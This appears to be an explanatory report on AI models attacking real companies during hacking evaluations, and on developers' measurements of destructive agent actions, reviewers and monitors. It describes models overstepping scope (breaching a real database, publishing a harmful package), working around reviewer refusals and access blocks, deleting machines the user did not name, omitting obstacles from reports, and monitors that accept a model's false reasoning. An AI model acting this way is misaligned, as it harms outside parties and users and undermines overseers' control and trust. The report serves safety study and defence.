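| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A company with almost the same name as the fictional target | Recognised a real system and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | PyPI, the public registry of Python software, where it published a harmful package that 15 outside systems installed | Suspected the truth, argued itself out of it and continued |
| An internal research model | 1 | A company unconnected with the exercise | Stopped |

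### How the false premise widened the permission

The models had permission to attack a fictional company. The prompts didn't list the systems that belonged to the exercise or limit where a model could look for the flag. In a sealed environment this would have done little harm, because the models could only have reached systems that were part of the exercise. But once the environment was open, the permission seemed to cover any system on the internet. The permission depended on the network being sealed, which nobody had checked.

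Opus 4.7 spent most of its run on the intended target without finding the flag. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found a real company, which it mistook for the fictional one mainly because they shared a name. The model extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the real company's data.

Opus 4.7 thought the company was real. Its written reasoning mentions a real website and real users, but the model concluded that the company must be part of the exercise because it had a matching name and was reachable from the exercise network.

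For Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), researchers cut the saved transcripts at chosen points, asked the models questions or changed some of the text, and had the models continue from there many times. Opus 4.7 said in 89% of answers that the company was real, and in 75% that its own access to the company's system was authorised. When the researchers then asked who had authorised it, and whether the authorisation covered a real company's production system, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. In repeated runs of key moments, however, it questioned ownership or authorisation unprompted in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

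The researchers also tested whether evidence about reality or evidence about permission would stop it.

| What the researchers added to the transcript | Acted on the real system | Went beyond reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

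Evidence about permission made a large difference, but more proof that the company was real made almost none, since the model already accepted that it was. For this model, a state check that only covered whether the target was real would have found no error and prevented nothing. The check would also have had to establish whether the company had agreed to take part.

### How Mythos 5 argued itself back into the simulation

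Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation. According to Anthropic, its stated reasons were that it did not recognise the certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, and that the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. The certificates and the date were both genuine.

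The mistake is easier to see with the standard rule for updating a belief:

odds of a simulation after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | simulation) / P(evidence | reality)

Evidence favours a simulation only if it is more likely in a simulation than in reality. A date later than the model's training data does not meet this test, because models are always used after their training data ends and should expect to see later dates in the real world. Unfamiliar certificates are slightly better evidence, because somebody who simulates the internet may have to make their own, but a model can check them. The internal research model did so in its run and found that a certificate authority exactly matched the genuine, publicly known one.

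A model's prior expectations also matter. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, so a model that trusted the prompt would have to conclude that anything resembling the internet was a copy. Training may also have contributed. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

Mythos 5 also never reconsidered whether the systems it was dealing with were real. When automated security scanners installed its package, it described them as scripted actors in the exercise. An agent that interprets all evidence that a system is real as part of a simulation cannot discover its mistake.

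To test how far the context had distorted the model's reading, the researchers showed each tool output from the run, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so for about 1% during the run. This probably exaggerates the gap, because the researchers asked the copies directly, while the model in the run had no particular reason to comment on each output. But it did comment on most of them, and it described 72% as part of the simulation.

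Its stated belief also grew firmer during the run. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in as many as 88% of its answers to follow-up questions. About 200 actions later, the figure was about 15%, and by the time it published the package, it was close to zero.

Even a well-founded belief that the target was simulated might not have justified the attack. An engineer who thought there was a 5% chance that somebody was using a database would check again before deleting it. In one replayed exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2%. Across similar exchanges, it withdrew its admission of possible harm 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions 7% of the time.

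Stronger evidence that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. When it was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it continued in about 45% of replays either way. It gave up its original route only when a tool output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

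### The model that stopped

The internal research model examined the question more closely. After the exercise's own machine shut down on schedule, the model used about 50,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) trying to work out whether the internet it had reached was real. Some of the evidence wrongly suggested a simulation. For example, a well-known public file store was missing, and some replies came back implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the internet and that other organisations' machines were targets meant for other competitors. Later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it.

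In July, Anthropic noted that the internal model, which had stopped, was the newest of the three and called the pattern "consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately", but warned that it would need more tests to be confident. Later tests suggest that the model may have stopped by luck. When the researchers replayed the run from the moment of recognition, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, compared with under 1% for Mythos 5 and none for Opus 4.7, the two older models. Evidence that the company was real did affect the internal model's behaviour, but usually not enough to make it back off. It never backed off when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and always did when they started its reasoning with a statement that the company was real.

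### Operational failure or alignment failure

Anthropic wrote in July that the incidents were closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. Anthropic had given the models false information, and they had kept to their assigned task. Closing the connection would have prevented every incident.

The same post, however, says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to "fall short of ideal behavior", whatever the model believed about its environment. If that is right, the false statement can't fully excuse the model. An open connection explains how the models reached real systems, but not why Mythos 5 dismissed the evidence it found there. The operational account is weakest for Opus 4.7, which knew it had reached a real company.

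Anthropic itself moved towards this view. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, lists operational security as a cause alongside two alignment problems, which the assessment of 9 September identifies as biased reasoning and recklessness. The assessment also says that Anthropic's July claims about what the models believed were too strong, because they rested only on what the models said they believed. The confession by PocketOS's agent raised the same difficulty.

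It is unclear whether Mythos 5's stated belief was sincere. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described the question as private, and in 13% otherwise. Tools that try to translate the model's internal activity into words produced a "this is real" signal at 44 of the 234 actions where its reasoning referred to a simulation. These tools can produce false output, and Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive.

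The September assessment adds a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the July search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness kept the command from working. The model tried to end the task seven more times during the run. It also broke into an outside organisation's machine, which it took for part of the exercise, although it never described its environment as simulated. This incident fits the operational account better than the others do, because a working command would probably have ended the run before any harm. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and reported no further cases of similar severity.

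Two details in the assessment were corrected on 10 September: the harmful package had been available for less than an hour, rather than 90 minutes, and the internal model had got into one outside system after trying several. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* also carries a correction, which clarifies that the models did not "escape" their environment, because the connection was already open.

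### Reviews and criticism from outside

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and gives it access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published its findings as of early November 2026.

Two other METR publications are easy to mistake for them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. METR's report of 5 November is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that it is separate from the investigation.

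The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the models. It relied heavily on language models to classify the results, and has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage. Another weakness of the replays is that a model may continue an attack partly because the transcript already contains one.

Critics focused on oversight. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher who welcomed the disclosure but was concerned that nobody seemed to have monitored the tests in real time. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objects that the earliest of the three incidents went undetected for about three months and that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught them. The January incident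 strengthens this objection, because Anthropic did not find it until August.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the fault lies in the supply chain for evaluations, since one partner built all the environments. The shared supplier explains the open connection, but not why the models behaved differently once they were outside. Johnson (2026) reports in *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* that Irregular blamed "human oversight" in its own review, and that it maintains that fully testing a model's hacking skills requires internet access. If so, some future tests can't rely on a sealed network.

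### Safeguards for the premise and for the response

Anthropic now asks its testing partners to follow several practices that address the false premise. It asks them to verify before every evaluation that the network is isolated, and to have the model try to break out under close supervision. It also asks them to confirm that the exercise can be solved, because agents tend to look elsewhere when a target is offline or a task is impossible. In three of the four incidents, the model did so after failing to reach its target or find the flag.

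Every prompt should also state which systems are in scope and phrase limits as instructions, so that the limits on the agent's permission do not depend on its picture of the network. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and a model that relies on it may take the real internet for a fake one.

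However, an instruction can become less effective over a long run. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 of its scope immediately before its next turn, it stopped in 90% of replays. When it had worked for three turns since the reminder, it stopped in 40%. The original runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

Other safeguards are for agents that carry on despite evidence that their assumptions are wrong. The easiest to add is probably a working way for the agent to end the task. When the researchers told the internal model that it could stop without penalty if its environment had failed, it always stopped within four turns of finding its target gone.

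A monitor outside the agent can also stop it, but the monitor may accept the agent's false belief. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Claude Code's automatic check on proposed actions would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. Anthropic suggests that the internal model's run looked unusually like a normal exercise, which the check had instructions to allow. The live monitors of Anthropic's partners should therefore receive the list of systems in scope to check each target against.

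Some of Anthropic's training exercises make a task impossible and reward the model only for accepting that it can't be done. Anthropic left early versions of these exercises out of Mythos 5's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now calls leaving them out a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, and a version with more of this training averaged 2.8.

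Newer models also did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, this time correctly, that the environment was simulated. The results therefore don't establish how these models would treat a real company they had mistaken for a fictional one. Testing this would require a simulation that a careful agent would treat as real, which Anthropic says is difficult to build.

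## Developers' measurements of approvals, automatic reviewers and destructive actions

Anthropic and OpenAI also measure more ordinary mistakes by their agents, such as deleting the wrong branch or overwriting a user's work. Both companies are reporting on their own products, and no independent group appears to have repeated the measurements.

### How often people approve

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and a later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives 97%. Users aren't necessarily careless, because most prompts probably concern harmless commands. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude asks them to approve, so they do refuse things when they read them. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a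 mode that never asks for approval.

To test people's attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

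The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so an engineer protecting a production database would probably do better. The study also used commands that look dangerous to anyone who reads them. A request to delete `db-6120` looks no more dangerous than a request to delete `db-7041`, so the reviewer's 89% isn't evidence that it would catch a request to delete the wrong database. An attentive person could miss the mistake too, unless the prompt showed something else about the database, such as its last connection.

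### What the automatic reviewer reads

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second language model replaces the person who approves commands. File reads, searches and edits inside the project folder go ahead without review. For most other actions, the reviewer first makes a quick decision and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, it reviews the same information again, this time reasoning in writing. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code prompts the user.

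In the design Anthropic first described, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, where an attacker could hide instructions. When Anthropic left both in, the reviewer did worse on a set of real dangerous actions. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions users had plainly requested.

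Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve, make an honest mistake about what a resource is or who owns it, follow hostile instructions, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the reviewer to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes, but a reviewer that reads only the transcript can't check what a resource is or who owns it.

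Suppose the shop's engineer asks the agent to delete the old test database. The agent lists the databases, confuses the two test databases and requests the deletion of `db-6120`. The reviewer receives the engineer's message and the agent's two calls, but not the list that the first call returned. If the agent had correctly chosen `db-7041`, only the number in the reviewer's transcript would have been different, so the reviewer has no basis for blocking one deletion and allowing the other. Zhao and colleagues proved the same limit for agents whose search hides a second matching record.

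The reviewer can still block both deletions. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent finds the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it. The reviewer blocks the deletion because the user may have meant a different job, or the job may belong to somebody else. This is sensible when the target is unconfirmed, but it's a permission check. Because the user never named this job, the reviewer would block the deletion even if the agent had found the right one.

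By August, Anthropic had given the reviewer some live information. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the reviewer sees the repository's current state. Before the agent publishes code, the reviewer checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. These state checks cover code repositories and would not help the shop with its databases. Neither post describes a general ability to query other systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that risky actions may get through when the user's intent is ambiguous or Claude lacks context about the environment.

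### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic measured the reviewer's errors on three sets of actions.

| Actions | Number | Error | Quick decision only | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Blocks a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Allows a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send private data elsewhere | 1,000 | Allows a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

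The second look removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure comes from about nine misses in 52 actions, so even with a random sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample was not random, because Anthropic took the actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. It would therefore leave out a case in which an agent deleted the wrong database and nobody noticed.

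In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might say "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer might treat this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. These misses are failures of the permission check, but they don't show that false beliefs about the system are less common, because employees can more easily spot an action they never requested than one aimed at a plausible but wrong target.

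Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and a language model graded the harm. Because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, the auto-mode figure would be lower if the safety systems flagged harmless auto-mode sessions more readily, even if the reviewer had prevented nothing.

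A pilot with Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, provides better evidence that live information helps. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more context, including the repository's state and visibility, and the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. But Anthropic added rules about data at the same time, and the attacks were deliberately malicious, so the result doesn't show how much a state check helps on its own.

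### Destructive actions in OpenAI's tests

Developers publish their safety tests of a new model in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in realistic workplace applications, such as email and project management. OpenAI included ambiguous instructions, similar resources and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. The table shows how often each model caused an unwanted outcome, with and without a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation.

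| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These scores combine failures caused by mistaken beliefs with failures to respect permissions. An agent can buy the wrong item because two listings look alike, or buy something it has correctly identified as unauthorized. OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts these rates are based on, which matters most for the rates of zero. For example, zero failures in 300 attempts would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1%.

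The older test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is also a mixture. OpenAI gave models a coding task and inserted user changes that the models had to preserve.

| Model | Preserved the user's changes | Preserved them and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

A model that overwrites a change may have missed it, or may have seen it and gone ahead. Its written reasoning can sometimes show which. OpenAI found that Sol described planned deletions and changes to existing files more openly than GPT-5.5 did, which suggests that at least some of the damage was done knowingly. A model can also do well in the first column by doing nothing, since that preserves everything.

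Other tests in the Astra card measure only whether the model respects limits on what it may do. In one, Codex's automatic reviewer has just refused a command and told the model not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did. In another, the model meets a restriction such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. A better picture of the target would not have prevented these failures, because the model had already been refused or blocked.

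### The reported rise with GPT-5.6

The GPT-5.6 card confirms a rise, but in a broader category than destructive actions. OpenAI replayed records of its employees' coding work and had each model write a new final turn. A monitor then rated any misconduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, disabling monitoring, or uploading sensitive files to unapproved services. Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw a similar increase in its own use of the model, although it describes the absolute rates as low.

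Users reported deletions soon after the release. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes one case in which the agent wrote that it had "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests" and cleared a database's tables. In another, an investor lost most of the files on his Mac after giving the agent full access. These reports show that the problem reached customers, but not how often it happened.

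OpenAI later ran a similar simulation on 54,218 tasks. Sol received 73 flags at level 3 or above (0.135%) and Astra received 34 (0.063%). All four examples OpenAI gives for Astra involve permission. In one, the agent was investigating duplicate notifications when it extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, which is how the PocketOS agent found its token. The monitor may undercount false beliefs because it relies on the model's reasoning, and a confidently mistaken model can give a sensible reason for deleting the wrong thing.

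OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, which the blogger Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. Such an omission can leave the user falsely believing, for example, that a backup succeeded.

### One score with two possible causes

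A single score can obscure what went wrong, as an incident from OpenAI's internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. A user authorised the deletion of virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The agent could not find those names where it looked, so it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped their running processes and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost. OpenAI describes this as destructive cleanup on machines that the user did not name.

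The agent may have believed that the user had the names wrong and meant machines 5 to 7. Or it may have known that it had no authority over those machines and deleted them to finish the job. The monitor's summary fits either explanation. In the invented results below, a developer gives two models 100 such tasks each.

| What the model does | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes only what the user meant | 94 | 94 |
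| Deletes something else, believing that the user meant it | 5 | 1 |
| Deletes something else, knowing that the user did not authorise it | 1 | 5 |
| Destructive-action rate | 6% | 6% |

If the developer successfully trains both models never to delete anything they believe is unauthorised, model B's rate falls to 1%. Model A's falls only to 5%, because in the remaining cases it believes it has permission. The developer could have told the models apart by repeating the failed tasks with the correct identifiers. Most of model A's errors should then disappear, while most of model B's should remain.

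In the real case, a gate that allowed deletion only of machines 1 to 3 would have worked with either explanation.

### Anthropic's system cards and outside checks

Anthropic's system cards give less detail about destructive actions. In May, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7.

The September card for Mythos 5.1 covers a class of unwanted actions that Anthropic found in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single response from the model, and one task can require hundreds, so this figure can't be compared with OpenAI's rate of 0.063% of tasks.

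Both companies rely heavily on language models as graders. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's graders come largely from the same family as the model they assess, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. A model may also behave better when it suspects a test. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded those cases, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, but it may have suspected a test in other cases without writing that down.

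Another LessWrong critique, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, argues that Astra improved most on tests resembling a known incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. On one such test, the rate of attacks on an out-of-scope system fell from 55.4% to zero. The critique estimates only a two- to threefold improvement in realistic work. This matches the workplace results with the confirmation policy, but without the policy the rate of unwanted outcomes fell more than fivefold, so the critique somewhat understates the change in the model itself.

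Outside organisations have run related tests, often in cooperation with the developers. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to hostile instructions, which provides little evidence about agents acting on the wrong targets. The UK's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where somebody seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked out-of-scope software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.
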